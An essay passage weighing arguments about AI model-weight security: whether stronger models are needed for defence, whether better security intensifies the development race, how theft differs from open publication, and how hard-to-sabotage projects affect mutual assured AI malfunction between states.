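Another argument for pressing on is that advanced AI may be the best tool for protecting AI. Amodei expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that a large project might one day use enough AIs to fix its own flaws that even a state would struggle to break in. They say it is still unknown whether AI will help defenders more than attackers.

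The argument that developers need stronger models to improve security has some merit. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in its training environment before it resumed work in October. But those agents ran on models OpenAI already had, and developers can do plenty of other security work without a stronger model, such as isolating networks and reducing the number of people with access to weights. A developer that wants to train the next model for the sake of security should be able to explain what that model would do that the current one can't. It would also have to protect the new weights with the old defences while the new model worked on improving them, and thieves would want the weights most during that period.

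### Whether better security encourages racing

Securing AI developers might also backfire by making the race worse, according to the short post *Hot Take*. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever got to powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Each improvement in security might therefore attract more investment and speed up development.

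The main difficulty with this argument, which the post also describes, is that states can probably steal models today, which should make investors reluctant to fund them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely explanation is that developers earn most of their money by selling access to their models, and a foreign government with a secret copy doesn't take many of their customers. If so, better protection against states would change the commercial incentive only slightly. The argument also leaves out misuse, and the post concedes that security looks much better to anyone mainly worried about that.

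In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger its research added, so they would slow down to the pace a common rule would set. Theft doesn't have this effect, because the thief shares nothing with the victim's other competitors, who go on racing. The thief is also likely to remove the stolen AI model's safeguards. Gan notes that even real open releases fall short of the ideal, since they arrive late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

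The effect on governments is more worrying. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for preventing a race, relies on each country being able to sabotage any project that threatens to give another country overwhelming power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it works less well as projects become harder to sabotage. If hacking and covert damage no longer worked, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data centre, which could escalate to nuclear war.

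SL5 security might remove a fairly safe way for a frightened rival to slow down the most advanced projects. That risk is real, but leaving the weights exposed would be a poor way to reduce it, because weaknesses that let a rival damage a model would often let the rival copy it too. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals could instead let them verify limits on what it trains, as Amodei hopes the United States and China might eventually do.
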